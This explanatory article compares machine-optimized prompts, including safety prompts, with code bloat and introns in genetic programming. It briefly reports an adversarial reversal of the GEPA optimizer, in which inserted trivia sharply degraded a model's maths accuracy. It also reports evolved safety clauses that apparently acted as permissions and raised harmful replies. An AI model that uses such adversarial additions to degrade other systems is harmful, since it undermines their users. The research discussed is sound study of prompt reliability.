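# Separating functional from inert text in machine-optimized safety instructions

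## How machines write and revise instructions for AI systems

Prompt optimization is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model perform better at a task. A language model is a program that continues text, which it takes in and produces as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and on the text it is given. Changing the text is usually much cheaper than retraining the weights, and software now does much of the rewriting that engineers used to do by hand.

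Prompts written by an optimizer can be hard to review. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such optimizer and reports results on several tasks, including a privacy benchmark called PUPA. In that task, a trusted model receives a user's question, which may contain personal details such as names or places, and must write a request that gets a good answer from a stronger outside model without revealing those details. The search began with a two-sentence prompt that scored 82.26 out of 100. An early rewrite filled a page and scored 90.99. Later ones reached 94.44 and 94.67, and the winning version runs to several hundred words, with headings, sub-headings, a list of pitfalls and a closing summary. Parts of it look redundant. The demand for an explanation of the privacy measures appears in three places, and the warning against only lightly obscuring a name appears in two. Some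 of the examples contain odd specifics, such as an internal system called Yoda, that seem to come from the training questions.

The score applies to the document as a whole, so it doesn't help a reviewer who must approve the prompt before use decide which sentences to trust, keep or question. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, think the main advantage of prompts over retrained weights is readability, because a person can see what the search has learned and delete anything unwelcome. But they also report that optimized prompts contain distracting and unhelpful instructions that make them harder to read.

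### Safety text that machines have already written

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places in a model's context (the text it works from) before the user's request. A constitution is a set of written principles or rules meant to govern how an AI system behaves. People wrote the best-known example, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and judgement the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses it in training. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times that of the system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5.

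Researchers also use the word "constitution" for much shorter rule lists, some of which machines write. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) learns constitutions for tagging private information in legal, medical and financial documents. One learned rule for court documents is to mark specific dates as private when they belong to a birth, a death or another personal event, and to leave vague phrases such as "on a day in June" unmarked. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) evolves behavioural rules for AI agents that share a small simulated world.

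Other projects optimize what most people would recognize as safety instructions. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), a model writes its own safety guidelines, then revises them after seeing which harmful requests it failed to refuse and which harmless ones it refused. The score averages the refusal rate on harmful requests and the answer rate on harmless ones. *SafeEvolve* (2026) includes a template for rewriting an agent's safety prompt from summaries of failed and successful runs. The template requires each edit to stay "bounded and auditable". *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) has a model propose changes, one at a time, to a safety prompt and the filters around it, and keeps a change only if it passes a test of both harm and needless refusal.

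Most of the evidence on optimized prompts comes from ordinary tasks. GEPA's six benchmarks cover question answering, fact checking, mathematics and following precise formatting instructions, and only one of them, PUPA, is about protecting people.

### Token search and revision by a language model

Optimizers fall into two families, and they leave a reviewer with very different things to read.

Token search looks for the sequence of *T* tokens from a vocabulary *V* that produces the highest reward when a model is prompted with it. Trying all |*V*|^*T* combinations is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token prompts. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a small network to pick the tokens one after another. Once the prompt is complete, the network receives a reward based on how well a frozen language model does the task with it.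 An older method, AutoPrompt, uses gradients from inside the model to decide which tokens to swap. The reward does not favour grammar, and the prompts that Deng and colleagues obtained were often "ungrammatical gibberish". These prompts still worked, and they kept much of their effect on models other than the one used in the search. Attackers use similar strings to make models misbehave, and *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) examines how models interpret them.

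In the second family of methods, a language model rewrites the instructions. *Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) lists several variants: APE has a model generate candidate instructions from demonstrations, OPRO shows it past instructions with their scores, and EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts. GEPA also belongs to this family. These methods all produce ordinary prose.

Prompts in the second family are readable, which is an obvious gain, but functional text is also hardest to tell from inert text in these prompts. Nobody mistakes a string of gibberish for a principle, whereas an instruction never to retain exact dates looks like a functional rule even if deleting it would change nothing. The fluency of an instruction is no evidence of whether it has an effect.

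### How GEPA works

GEPA uses a target model, which follows the prompt to do the task, and an optimizer model, which proposes revisions to the prompt. The two can be different models, and the optimizer can be more expensive because it runs far less often. Biddulph and Carroll, for example, used a mid-sized open model as the target and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as optimizers.

The search keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which starts with only the seed. It also needs separate sets of examples for learning and validation. PUPA supplies 111 examples for each, plus 221 held out for the final test.

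1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and runs the target model with it on a small random batch of learning examples. Agrawal and colleagues use a batch of three. Each attempt by a model at one task is a rollout.
2. The optimizer model receives the current prompt along with the inputs, the target model's outputs, the scores and any written feedback. On PUPA the feedback simply splits the score into answer quality and leakage of personal details.
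3. The optimizer model works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt. Its own instructions direct it to identify "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in, on the grounds that the target model may not have that information later.
4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three examples. If the average score has gone up, the prompt survives. Otherwise GEPA discards it.
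5. A surviving prompt runs on the whole validation set and enters the pool with a separate score for each validation example.

When the budget of rollouts is gone, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation set.

The choice of the next parent in step 1 is less obvious than it looks. Always revising the prompt with the best average tends to get stuck: the search finds one good strategy, keeps polishing it and runs out of budget. GEPA samples from a Pareto frontier instead. In general a Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option beats across the board, meaning that no rival is at least as good on every count and better on one. GEPA counts each validation example as a separate objective and applies a stricter rule, under which a prompt has to achieve the top score on at least one example to stay eligible. Some invented scores show the effect:

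| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

Prompt A leads on one example and prompt B on two, so GEPA picks A as the next prompt to revise with probability one third and B with probability two thirds. Prompt C leads on no examples and can't be picked, even though it has the best average and would be returned if the search stopped here. GEPA keeps A in the running because it may contain a useful technique the others lack. This rule seems to help. With the small open model Qwen3 8B as the target, the search scored 91.85 on the final PUPA test, against 85.45 for a version that always revised the prompt with the best average. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target, the full method raised the test score from 78.57 to 94.47.

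The loop can leave inert text in its output for two reasons. First, the test in step 4 applies to the rewrite as a whole. If the optimizer model adds ten sentences and two of them fix the errors in the batch, all ten are kept. Second, a rewrite must improve the score to be accepted. One that only deleted inert sentences would score the same as its parent, apart from random variation in the target model's answers, and be rejected. Thareja and colleagues come closer to testing the parts, because their system adds, edits or removes one rule at a time. But it also accepts a change only when the batch score rises, and removing a rule that does nothing does not raise the score.

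Testing each part of a prompt takes many rollouts, which is one reason to leave the parts untested. Validation already takes up most of GEPA's rollouts, and Zhou and Cheng point out that the original loop also spends effort on batches where every answer is right, leaving nothing to revise. If a finished prompt has forty sentences, deleting each in turn and rerunning PUPA's 111 validation examples would take 4,440 rollouts, compared with 2,426 for the entire GEPA search on that task with Qwen3 8B.

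### The older relative

The "G" in GEPA stands for "genetic", and the loop has a close precedent in genetic programming, a method for breeding computer programs by artificial evolution. Genetic programming starts with a population of programs, often random ones, and gives each a fitness score for how well it does the job. Selection favours the fitter programs as parents. Crossover swaps parts between two parents to make offspring, and mutation replaces a random part of a program with another. The offspring form the next generation, and the process repeats until a program is good enough. GEPA evolves prompts instead of programs and uses the task score as fitness. Its mutation is the optimizer model's rewrite, which is far better informed than a random change. For systems with several prompts, an optional crossover combines improved prompts from two lines of descent in which different parts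 of the system were changed. Genetic programming matters here because its practitioners have spent decades working with programs that accumulate code with no effect on the output (introns) and grow without a matching gain in fitness (bloat).

### Functional and inert text

Text is functional if removing it changes the target model's behaviour in a stated set of situations, and inert if removing it changes nothing that matters in those situations. A claim that a sentence is inert means little until someone specifies the model and the situations.

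Take a made-up prompt for the privacy task:

> Rewrite the user's question without names, addresses or dates. If the question contains a password, send nothing. Return only the rewritten question.

A test set might consist of a hundred everyday questions about travel, homework and cover letters, none of which contains a password. Deleting the instruction's second sentence doesn't change the rewritten questions, so the sentence is inert on this test set. The same sentence is functional on a second test set, in which ten of the questions are replaced with ones where the user has pasted in a login. The target model sends none of those passwords when the sentence is present, but sends some when it is deleted.

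The result also depends on the model. A more cautious target model might hold back passwords without being instructed to, in which case the sentence would be inert for that model on both test sets. Khan and colleagues saw something similar with clauses their search had produced to stop one model from refusing harmless requests. When they moved the clauses to a second model, there was nothing to fix, because that model had not been refusing the harmless test requests. Agrawal and colleagues got a more encouraging result with whole prompts. Prompts optimized on Qwen3 8B still scored 90.05 on PUPA when GPT-4.1 Mini used them, though this doesn't show whether the same sentences are functional in both models.

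Whether a clause seems inert also depends on what is measured. Deleting the third sentence of the made-up prompt may cause the target model to add a polite preamble to every request. That could break a program that expects the bare question, but a score that counts only leaked details would not change. The clauses that Khan and colleagues evolved raise a more serious version of this problem. On the second model, they did not help with needless refusals, so someone who looked only at refusals would have classed them as inert. Yet harmful replies increased with the evolved prompt in place. The increase was too small to rule out chance, but Khan and colleagues concluded that clauses of this kind act as permissions.

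Text that is irrelevant to the task is not necessarily inert. Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's objective, so that it searched for additions that would make a model fail while the prompt still described the task correctly. It produced a prompt for competition mathematics that included scattered trivia, such as that honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on 30 problems, with five attempts at each, fell from 76% to 10%. Most of its responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The model did well with the clean prompt, which contained the same formatting instruction, so the trivia and the instruction together caused the drop.

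## Why evolved programs fill with code that does nothing

Inert code is easier to identify in an evolved program than inert text is in a prompt. If a program takes only a few true-or-false inputs, a researcher can run it on every combination of them. Code that doesn't affect the output in any of those runs is unconditionally inert.

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. Functions such as AND and OR sit where the tree branches, inputs sit at the leaves, and the answer emerges at the root. The program x AND (x OR y) has five nodes (two functions and three leaves), and its complete behaviour fits in a small table:

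| x | y | x OR y | x AND (x OR y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column always matches the first, so the five-node program x AND (x OR y) returns the same result as x alone. The leaf y is an intron in a strong sense, because the program still returns x if any other expression takes its place, even one with a thousand nodes. Other code, such as the bracket (x OR y), is safe to delete but not to replace with arbitrary code. Cutting the program down to x doesn't change the output, but replacing the bracket with y gives x AND y, which returns 0 instead of 1 when x is 1 and y is 0.

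### Code that cannot reach the output, and code that runs to no effect

*On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) distinguishes structurally ineffective code from semantically ineffective code. Structurally ineffective code is not connected to the program's output. For instance, in a program that is a list of instructions instead of a tree, an instruction may store a number in a register that the output never depends on.

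Some code can't affect the output because it sits in a branch that never runs. In one popular test problem, the program steers a simulated ant along a trail of food. The function IfFoodAhead runs its first branch if there is food in front of the ant and its second branch if there isn't. In the evolved program IfFoodAhead(Move, IfFoodAhead(Left, Right)), Left never runs, because the program reaches the inner test only when there is no food ahead. *How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (Wilson and Kaur, 2013) excludes such introns from its analysis by recording only the instructions that the program executes.

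That trick fails for semantically ineffective code, which does run. Banzhaf and Bakurov give the example 0 × 3 × X₁, which the computer evaluates every time and always finds to be 0. Finding such code requires comparing outputs, and they say that it makes up most of the bloat in tree programs. On five regression problems, they replaced subtrees with the smallest equivalent ones, and the average tree shrank by a factor of two to three. They counted subtrees as equivalent if they gave the same outputs on the training examples, so some of the removed code could still matter on other data.

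### The growth equation

Introns explain how a program can be longer than necessary, but not why programs keep growing. *GP Theory and its Applications*, a chapter in a 2008 textbook by Poli, Langdon and McPhee, describes how bloat usually develops. Average program size stays roughly flat for some generations and then climbs quickly. Some growth is legitimate, because the first random programs are often too small to solve the problem.

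Under standard subtree crossover, any systematic change in mean program length has to come from selection, provided the two parents are equally likely to play either role. A child starts as a copy of its first parent, loses one randomly chosen subtree and receives a randomly chosen subtree from the second parent. Since the parents' roles are interchangeable, the removed and inserted subtrees have the same average size, and crossover doesn't change the expected mean length set by selection. Poli and McPhee proved this in the early 2000s. Their later report, *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (2008), rewrites the result to show its link to Price's theorem, which relates evolutionary change in a trait to the covariance between that trait and fitness.

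The formula is simple when selection is fitness-proportional, meaning that a program's chance of becoming a parent is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. The expected mean length of the next generation is then the average of the current lengths, weighted by fitness. Subtracting the current mean gives

expected change in mean length = Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness

where the covariance is the mean of length times fitness, minus the mean length times the mean fitness. Take a population of four programs:

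| Length | Fitness | Chance of selection | Length × fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1/8 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | 20 |
| 15 | 2 | 1/4 | 30 |
| 20 | 3 | 3/8 | 60 |

The mean length is 12.5, the mean fitness is 2 and the mean of the products is 28.75. The covariance is 28.75 − 25 = 3.75, and dividing by the mean fitness gives an expected rise of 1.875, from 12.5 to 14.375. If all four programs had a fitness of 2, the covariance would be zero and the expected length would not change. Other selection schemes need a different formula, but with size-neutral crossover, mean length still changes only if selection favours some lengths over others.

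This equation has no term for introns and does not by itself explain bloat. It does show that any theory of bloat must explain why longer programs would be fitter on average, even though code that does nothing can't raise a program's score.

### Why longer programs come out ahead

The simplest proposal is hitchhiking. Inert code often sits next to useful code, and crossover copies the two together, much as GEPA keeps a whole rewrite because it contains a couple of good sentences. Researchers first described the effect in genetic algorithms, which evolve strings of bits, and Walter Tackett demonstrated it in tree programs in 1994. He found that growth stopped when selection ignored fitness and sped up when selection got stricter, as hitchhiking predicts. But every other theory that works through selection predicts much the same, so his results don't show that hitchhiking is the cause. It is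 also unclear why the inert code should keep getting bigger, because a short piece can hitchhike as well as a long one.

One possible reason programs grow is that size itself protects them against crossover, which damages programs more often than it improves them. If 50 of a program's 100 nodes are useful, a random cut hits useful code half the time. If inert code pads the same program to 1,000 nodes, the figure drops to 5%. The padded program scores no better than the shorter one, but more of its offspring work, so long programs become common among the fit. Tackett credited this idea to Andrew Singleton, and several groups developed it in 1994 and 1995. One version, McPhee and Miller's 1995 replication accuracy theory, covers any feature that helps a program produce offspring that behave as it does.

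If programs grow because extra code protects them from destructive operators, then more destructive operators should produce more growth. Banzhaf and Bakurov compared runs with 80% crossover and 20% mutation against runs with the rates reversed, using populations of 100 over 100 generations. They expected more bloat with more crossover, but found longer trees with more mutation. They suggest that mutation was the more destructive operator on these problems and that the extra code was a defence against it. That could be right, but they inferred the damage partly from the growth, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

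Terence Soule and James Foster proposed removal bias as a cause of program growth in 1998. Inactive code tends to lie low in the program tree, where subtrees are small. When crossover replaces an inactive subtree, the child keeps its parent's fitness. The removed subtree was probably smaller than average and its replacement was of average size, so the child is probably longer than its parent. The children that crossover damages should tend to be the ones that lost more code than they gained.

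*Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) explains the growth by the space of possible programs instead. The number of programs rises exponentially with length, but beyond a certain size, the share that behaves in any given way levels off. The textbook chapter illustrates this with trees built from NAND gates, which can compute 256 different functions of three inputs. As the trees get bigger, the proportion computing each function approaches a limit. Any behaviour therefore has far more long versions than short ones. Once improvements become rare, the search mostly finds new programs that are as good as the old ones, and most of those are long.

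On this view, bloat should occur even without crossover. Langdon and Poli tested that in a second paper the same year, *Fitness Causes Bloat: Mutation*. They evolved ant programs by mutation and compared runs with and without selection on fitness. The programs still grew, and the comparison pointed to selection as the cause, which is hard to explain if crossover alone causes bloat. In a later chapter, *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues again attributed bloat under common operators mainly to the exponential shape of the search space.

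However, the abundance of long programs can't fully explain why evolved programs grow. *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming* (2011) describes a system with a limit of 200 nodes, evolving programs to check whether an input contains an even or odd number of ones. About half of all possible programs had the maximum length, but the evolved programs were spread fairly evenly between roughly 10 and 50 nodes, and only about 10% had more than 100. The growth equation also implies that, with size-neutral crossover, a population doesn't drift towards long programs merely because there are more of them. Their abundance has to affect growth through selection, for instance because the children that keep a parent's behaviour are more often long than short.

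Crossover bias, the most recent of the main theories, explains program growth without introns. Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli published it in 2007. Crossover doesn't change the mean program length, but repeated swapping creates a great many tiny programs, including single nodes, and a few very long ones. Tiny programs can't solve most problems of interest, so selection discards them, which raises the mean. The next round of crossover then produces more tiny programs.

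Suppose crossover has left four programs with lengths 1, 5, 14 and 30, so the mean is again 12.5. The single-node program has a fitness of 0 and the others each have a fitness of 2. Length makes no difference to fitness among the three that work, yet the expected mean length of the next generation is 49/3, or about 16.3.

Dignum and Poli's experiments confirmed the first half of the theory, that crossover without selection produces an excess of short programs. As Banzhaf and Bakurov describe it, the theory also implies that bloat will be worse if crossover has time to spread out program lengths before selection starts. The theory can't explain why programs grow under mutation alone.

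These theories are compatible, and several of the effects may occur in the same run. A model that Wolfgang Banzhaf and William Langdon built in 2002 suggests that bloat can arise under very simple conditions. Each "program" in it was just a fitness value, an amount of active code and an amount of inactive code, and mutation had no bias towards growth. According to Poli, Langdon and McPhee, the model still showed effects very similar to those in real runs. It contained no trees, so a tendency for inactive code to sit low in the tree can't be necessary for those effects. But a model this simple may behave like genetic programming for different reasons. In their 2008 textbook, Poli, Langdon and McPhee concluded that the field still lacked a single accepted theory of bloat.

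### What happens when evolution keeps going

Most experiments stop soon after they find a solution, but Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let evolution continue for thousands of generations. The task was to evolve a six-multiplexer, a circuit that uses two of its six binary inputs to select which of the other four to output. Fitness was the number of correct outputs across all 64 possible input combinations. Each run had a population of 500 programs built with the functions AND, OR, NAND and NOR, and used crossover without mutation. Each parent was the fittest of seven programs drawn at random. A run ended after 10,000 generations or when a program tree reached a million nodes.

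The program trees grew very quickly at first and kept growing after a perfect program appeared. In the first run, all 500 programs had perfect scores by generation 312, but growth continued, though less steadily, until a tree reached the million-node limit in generation 5,355.

When every program is equally fit, the growth equation predicts no rise in mean length. Length still rose because the population rarely stayed perfect for long. After generation 312, about a third of generations contained only perfect programs, 28% contained one failure and 18% contained two. Failures tended to be smaller than average and never became parents, so removing them raised the mean slightly. With one failure in the population, only about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that choose parents in each generation involve any difference in fitness. The effect is therefore tiny in a single generation, but it was enough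 to increase mean length over thousands of generations.

In the generations without failures, mean size could rise or fall. Langdon also saw long declines, some too sustained to be a random walk. He suspected that evolution had produced smaller programs unusually resistant to crossover, but he found no hard evidence for that.

The growth consisted almost entirely of useless code. One perfect program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. Another perfect program, from generation 500, had a similar working part, with 141 effective instructions out of 16,831. In both, the effective code was clustered around the root.

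Introns in the strict sense were not enough to explain how safe these programs were from crossover. If one input of an AND is always 0, the output is always 0, and anything attached to the other input is an intron that crossover can rewrite freely. The subtree producing the 0 is different, because a change there might make it produce something else. Langdon calls such a subtree a constant, and deep trees generate them easily. He measures the information in a subtree's 64 answers with the entropy

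S = −64 (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

where p is the fraction of answers that are 1 and q the fraction that are 0. A single input is 1 half the time and scores 64 bits. The AND of two different inputs is 1 a quarter of the time and scores 51.92. Later functions can lose more information but can't restore what has gone, and in a deep subtree the loss may be total, leaving the same answer in all 64 cases.

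These constants were very hard to disturb. Over the 500 generations after every program in the population first had a perfect score, 99.6% of children differed from their first parent only in code beneath a constant. An average of fewer than two of these children per generation lost the perfect score.

The same run also allows a comparison of removal bias and protection. Langdon examined 6,695 failed children whose parents had both been perfect. Of these, 3,428 were smaller than their first parent, which supplies the child's root, and 2,018 were larger, as expected under removal bias. But a much stronger pattern was that 90% of the first parents of failed children were smaller than the population average. At least at this late stage, the vulnerability of small programs mattered more than the size of the pieces that crossover removed, and the protection theory explains that better.

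Protection may also limit growth. The average program in the first run had 497 effective instructions. In a tree of *S* nodes, a random cut hits the effective part with a probability of about 497/*S*, so 500 children receive about 500 × 497/*S* such hits per generation, or one hit when trees average 248,500 nodes. In much larger trees, crossover seldom causes a failure, which leaves few differences in fitness to select on, and size drifts until the trees are small enough that damage becomes common again.

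Langdon tested this with ten runs of up to 100,000 generations, using a population of only 50 and no cap on tree size. The same calculation gives a limit of about 25,000 nodes. The trees grew far beyond that, peaking at between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average size had fallen to 6% of the peak or less. The median of the average tree size was 42,507 nodes. So there does seem to be a limit, though not a sharp one. Only two of these ten small populations ever produced a perfect program.

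The limit on growth depends on every program in the population reaching the same score. Langdon had predicted in an earlier paper, *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Runs of up to 600 generations reached that rate on continuous problems, where scores can differ by small amounts, but growth slowed on a discrete problem as the population converged. In his later work on fitting a sixth-degree polynomial, reported in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019), all ten runs with populations of 4,000 hit a limit of 15 million nodes before generation 10,000.

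### Whether introns are useful

If padding protects working code, deleting it during a run might do harm. John Koza, who established genetic programming as a field, reported in 1992 that pruning introns in every generation significantly reduced performance. Some researchers later added introns on purpose. In *Going Back to our Roots*, Timmis, Amos and colleagues mention this work and say that code growth both helps and harms the results.

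Banzhaf and Bakurov compare introns to non-coding DNA, which makes up 97–99% of the total by the estimates they cite. Biologists dismissed it as junk before finding that some of it controls when genes switch on and off. Banzhaf and Bakurov take this as a hint that introns may be useful too. The analogy is limited, since a stretch of DNA that regulates a gene is not inert by the definition used here. They also point out that code that makes a program hard to damage makes it hard to improve, because most changes have no effect.

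Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, found a way to test whether evolution needs introns. Their method generates each population from scratch, without crossover, using a grammar, which is a set of rules for building expressions. One rule might turn an expression into either a single variable or an operator with two further expressions. Each option starts with a weight of 1, and the program generator picks options in proportion to their weights. After scoring the population, the method multiplies an option's weight by 1.001 for each of the two best programs that used it and divides it by 1.001 for each of the two worst that did. It also changes a few weights at random.

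Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if introns are valuable in themselves, this method should either grow them or perform badly. Their test was to rediscover the Kelvin–Voigt law, a formula from materials science for how far a spring and a damper mounted side by side move under a constant force:

u(t) = (F/K)(1 − e^(−Kt/C))

where F is the force, K the stiffness of the spring, C the viscosity of the damper and t the time. They ran the new method and standard genetic programming 20 times each, with two million fitness evaluations per run. The version with separate weights for each level of the tree found the law in 5 of its 20 runs. Standard genetic programming never did. Average program size stayed nearly constant under the new method, whereas under standard genetic programming it dipped and then rose exponentially. (The best program in the standard runs stayed small even while the rest of the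 population swelled.) Ratle and Sebag concluded that intron growth isn't necessary for this kind of learning and may be a side effect of crossover. They also saw the result as a counterexample to the idea that selection on fitness makes bloat unavoidable.

The comparison is limited because it covers a single problem and the two methods differ in much more than crossover. The new method's grammar allowed only formulas with consistent physical units, so it never added metres to seconds. This gave it a large advantage over standard genetic programming. Ratle and Sebag state that it also beat a conventional method using a grammar, but they don't show those results. A cap on tree depth also restricted how far the new method's programs could grow.

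Their finding is compatible with Koza's. Introns may help a search that uses crossover by keeping working code intact from one generation to the next. They would then be useless to a method that never cuts programs up, and would contribute nothing to the finished program.

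## How genetic programming limits and removes useless code

Researchers first deleted introns after the search, which makes sense if introns are useful only during it. According to Banzhaf and Bakurov, the earliest simplification methods never returned the shortened programs to the population, but methods that intervene during the run soon overtook them. Waiting until the end can use a lot of computing resources, because oversized programs fill up memory and take longer to evaluate.

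Most of the methods that intervene look only at a program's size and score. They can keep programs short without identifying a single intron.

### Caps on size and depth

The simplest control is a cap on the number of nodes in a tree or on its depth, the number of levels from root to leaf. Many systems, including John Koza's early ones, replace a child that exceeds the cap with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the cap have more oversized children, so the system copies those parents more often. As a side effect, the population fills up with programs just under the cap. Depth caps tend to produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the depth limit, while size caps tend to produce long, stringy ones.

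Giving the oversized child a fitness of zero, or discarding it and trying again, easily avoids the copying. Choosing the cap is harder. If the cap is smaller than the shortest solution, the search can't succeed. One rule of thumb is to estimate the size of that solution and add 50% to 200%, which requires some idea of the answer in advance. A generous depth cap may hardly restrict program size, because a tree with 17 levels and two branches at every function can hold 131,071 nodes.

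Some systems change the genetic operators instead. Size-fair crossover measures the subtree it is about to remove and avoids replacing it with a much bigger one. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a piece of that same subtree, so the program always shrinks. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) suggests making deletions more likely than insertions.

### Subtracting a penalty for length

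Parsimony pressure is any rule of selection that favours shorter candidates. In its linear form, selection uses an adjusted fitness

adjusted fitness = f − c × ℓ

where f is the program's ordinary fitness, ℓ its length and c a constant, the parsimony coefficient. Everything depends on c. The table applies three values of it to the four-program population used earlier to illustrate the growth equation.

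| Length | Fitness | Adjusted, c = 0.01 | Adjusted, c = 0.12 | Adjusted, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.90 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 15 | 2 | 1.85 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 20 | 3 | 2.80 | 0.6 | −1 |

With c = 0.01 the penalty barely changes the expected mean length of the next generation, which is 14.33 compared with 14.375 without it. With c = 0.2 the fittest program ties for last place, and the search will drift towards tiny programs that solve nothing.

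A length-penalty coefficient that works well for one problem can work badly for another, or for a later stage of the same run. Ratle and Sebag note that the best trade-off at the start of evolution may not be the best at the end. *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) describes the usual failure, in which size comes to dominate fitness late in the run. By then most programs have similar scores. If two of them differ by 0.01 in fitness and by 100 nodes in length, even a coefficient of 0.001 lets length decide between them.

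### A penalty that cancels growth

Poli and McPhee found a way to calculate the coefficient. The growth equation gives the expected change in mean length as the covariance of length and fitness divided by mean fitness. Under a linear penalty, selection acts on f − cℓ, so the covariance that matters becomes

Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) = Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ)

because the covariance of length with itself is its variance. Expected growth is zero when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

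c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ)

In the example, the mean length is 12.5, and the four lengths differ from it by −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The squares of these differences average 31.25, which is the variance. The covariance is 3.75, so c = 3.75 / 31.25 = 0.12. With this c, the adjusted scores add up to 2, and weighting the lengths by them gives an expected length of (5 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.6) / 2 = 12.5, the same as the current mean.

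This coefficient is also the slope of the straight line that best fits fitness against length, so the penalty favors programs that are fitter than is typical for their length. The ten-node program ranks first, ahead of the twenty-node program with the highest raw score. If shorter programs are fitter on average, c is negative and the formula rewards length, because it is designed to keep mean length from falling as well as from rising.

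The covariance and variance change from one generation to the next, so the system has to recalculate c every time. It can also aim for a particular size. If Δ is the desired change in mean length, the same algebra gives

c = (Cov(ℓ, f) − Δ × mean fitness) / (Var(ℓ) − Δ × mean length)

To bring the example down from 12.5 to 12, Δ is −0.5 and c is 4.75 / 37.5, or about 0.127. Poli and McPhee report tight control of average size in their experiments. In 500-generation runs on the six-multiplexer, the mean followed a target that rose and fell between 100 and 200 nodes. With the plain formula for zero growth, the mean drifted a little but never grew out of control.

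If the only goal is to stop bloat, this is close to a complete solution, and it doesn't depend on which theory of bloat is right. But it controls only average length, so a population could stay at an average of 12.5 nodes indefinitely while introns made up a growing share of those nodes.

### Letting length break ties

*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes two approaches that don't combine fitness and length in a single formula. Lexicographic parsimony pressure compares fitness first and prefers the shorter program only if the scores are equal. Pareto parsimony pressure treats fitness and size as separate objectives and drops a program only if another is at least as good on both and better on one. In the example population, that rule drops only the fifteen-node program, because the ten-node program has the same fitness and is shorter. GEPA also keeps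 a Pareto frontier, but its objectives are scores on validation examples, not length. A weakness of Pareto parsimony pressure is that the best single-node program always survives, however useless, because no program can be shorter.

Lexicographic pressure never gives up fitness to make a program smaller, and it works very well on simple problems. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* analyses a simple algorithm that keeps one program, mutates it and decides whether the child should replace it. One of its two test problems, MAJORITY, uses trees whose leaves are variables or negated variables. A program scores a point for each variable that appears in it at least once and at least as often in plain form as negated. When ties go to the smaller tree, the algorithm prunes redundant leaves whenever there are many and otherwise improves the score easily. Without the tie-break, it still solves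 the problem efficiently, and the tree becomes only moderately larger than necessary.

A small change to the scoring makes the tie-break destructive. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) studies a version in which a variable earns its point only if its plain copies outnumber its negated copies by at least c. Suppose c is 2 and a variable is missing from the program. Adding one plain copy earns nothing, so the parent and child tie and the tie-break rejects the longer child. The search is then stuck unless a single mutation adds both copies needed to earn the point. Without the tie-break, the first copy, though useless on its own, can survive by chance until a second is added. A crossover that joins two whole parent trees eases the problem, but the paper acknowledges that this operator is far from practical use.

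Deleting inert code from a finished program does no harm. During a search, though, that code may be the first of two changes needed for an improvement, so deleting it can prevent the improvement. This harm is separate from the loss of protection from crossover, which is the usual explanation for Koza's result on pruning.

Lexicographic pressure has little effect on continuous tasks, because two programs almost never have exactly the same score and the length tie-break rarely applies. Bucketing creates ties by grouping programs with similar fitness and treating each group as equally fit. Direct bucketing sorts the population by fitness and divides it into a fixed number of equal groups. Ratio bucketing puts a fixed fraction of the population, say the worst half, in the bottom bucket, then the worst half of the remainder in the next, and so on. A population of 1,000 gives buckets of about 500,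 250, 125 and so on. The top buckets are small, so length plays little part in choosing among the best programs.

### Tournaments on fitness and length

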